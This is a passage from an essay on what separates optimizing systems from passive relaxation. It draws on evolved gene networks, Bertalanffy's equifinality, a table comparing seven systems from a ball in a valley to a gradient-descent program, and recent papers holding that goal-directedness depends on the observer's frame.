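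The best networks soon reached the highest fitness whether the noise was strong or weak. Kaneko then started the networks from random states, without noise. Those that had evolved with noise above a strength of about 0.02 reached the target from more than 40 per cent of these states. Roughly as many states led to the mirror image of the target, because the equations treat "on" and "off" alike. In networks that had evolved with less noise, the target's basin of attraction was tiny and was one of many.

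Selection had acted only on runs from a single starting state. The wide basin was a by-product, because a network that has to reach its target despite noise needs some distance between its path and the edge of the basin. Equifinality over a wide range of starting states can therefore result from selection under noise. But the networks that evolved with little noise were also selected and ended with tiny basins, while Bertalanffy's tank has a wide basin without any history of selection.

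*Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) notes that it is unclear what evolution implies about optimization, and compares organisms with physical limits instead. For example, vision can register individual photons, so it could hardly become more sensitive. The essay also asks anyone who claims that a system maximizes a quantity to explain what stops that quantity from growing without limit, and to derive experimentally testable predictions. These are good requirements for claims about how well something performs, but they do not identify optimizers by themselves, since a ball also reaches the lowest point its valley allows.

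### Seven systems compared

The table applies the criteria to seven systems. The second column assumes that an observer measures ordinary quantities such as temperature or position and treats all their values as equally likely.

| System | Improbable result | Gets past new obstacles | Small change resets target | Keeps using free energy | Selected or designed for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
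| Ball in a valley | Yes | Hardly any | No | No | No |
| Isolated metal bar | Yes | Some | No | No | No |
| Tank with fixed inflow | Yes | Hardly any | Yes, by the tap | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Flame at a gas seep | Yes | Few | Yes, by the gas flow | Yes | No |
| Thermostat and heater | Yes | Some | Yes, by the dial | Yes | Yes |
| Tree | Yes | Many | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-descent program | Yes | Few | Yes, by one number in the code | Yes | Yes |

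Only the last column separates the thermostat, tree and program from the clearly passive systems. The other columns describe what a system does, but each groups some passive system with a controlled one. The last column's drawback is that nobody can infer a system's history from its present behaviour. A thermostat and heater that came together by accident would keep a room just as warm as a factory-made set.

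Some recent authors conclude that no objective line separates optimizing systems from passive relaxation. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can describe any system with inputs and outputs as if it had a goal, so deciding which descriptions are meaningful requires a reference frame that the system itself does not supply. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) says that an existing measure of goal-directedness gives odd results in some cases and is impossible to calculate in others. It holds that such measures show only how well a model of a goal-seeking agent fits the system.

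The metal bar partly supports them, since whether it has a small target depends on how one describes it. But once an observer has chosen to measure a room's temperature in changing weather, it is a fact that a working thermostat holds that temperature nearly constant and that a cooling cup of coffee in the same room does not. Reports of optimization should therefore state the variables, the disturbances and the time allowed, just as a speed has to be stated relative to something.

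### Whether optimization needs openness

Openness in Bertalanffy's sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimization. An electric heater with a thermostat can regulate a sealed room that exchanges heat but no matter, and the builders can work in complete isolation until their stocks run out. The tank and the flame are open but do not correct anything, and Schlögl's reactor is open but has two final states.

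A weaker condition is necessary in the physical world. Part of a system can converge in full detail only if it interacts with something outside itself, even when the whole system is isolated. This follows from the microscopic argument about lost initial conditions. But a cup cooling in a room meets this condition as fully as a thermostat does, so meeting it does not distinguish an optimizing system from passive relaxation.

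Even this condition comes from the laws of physics, not from the idea of convergence. In the Game of Life, for example, a board with one live cell and an empty board both become empty at the next step. Nothing has left either board, and no trace remains of which one had the live cell.
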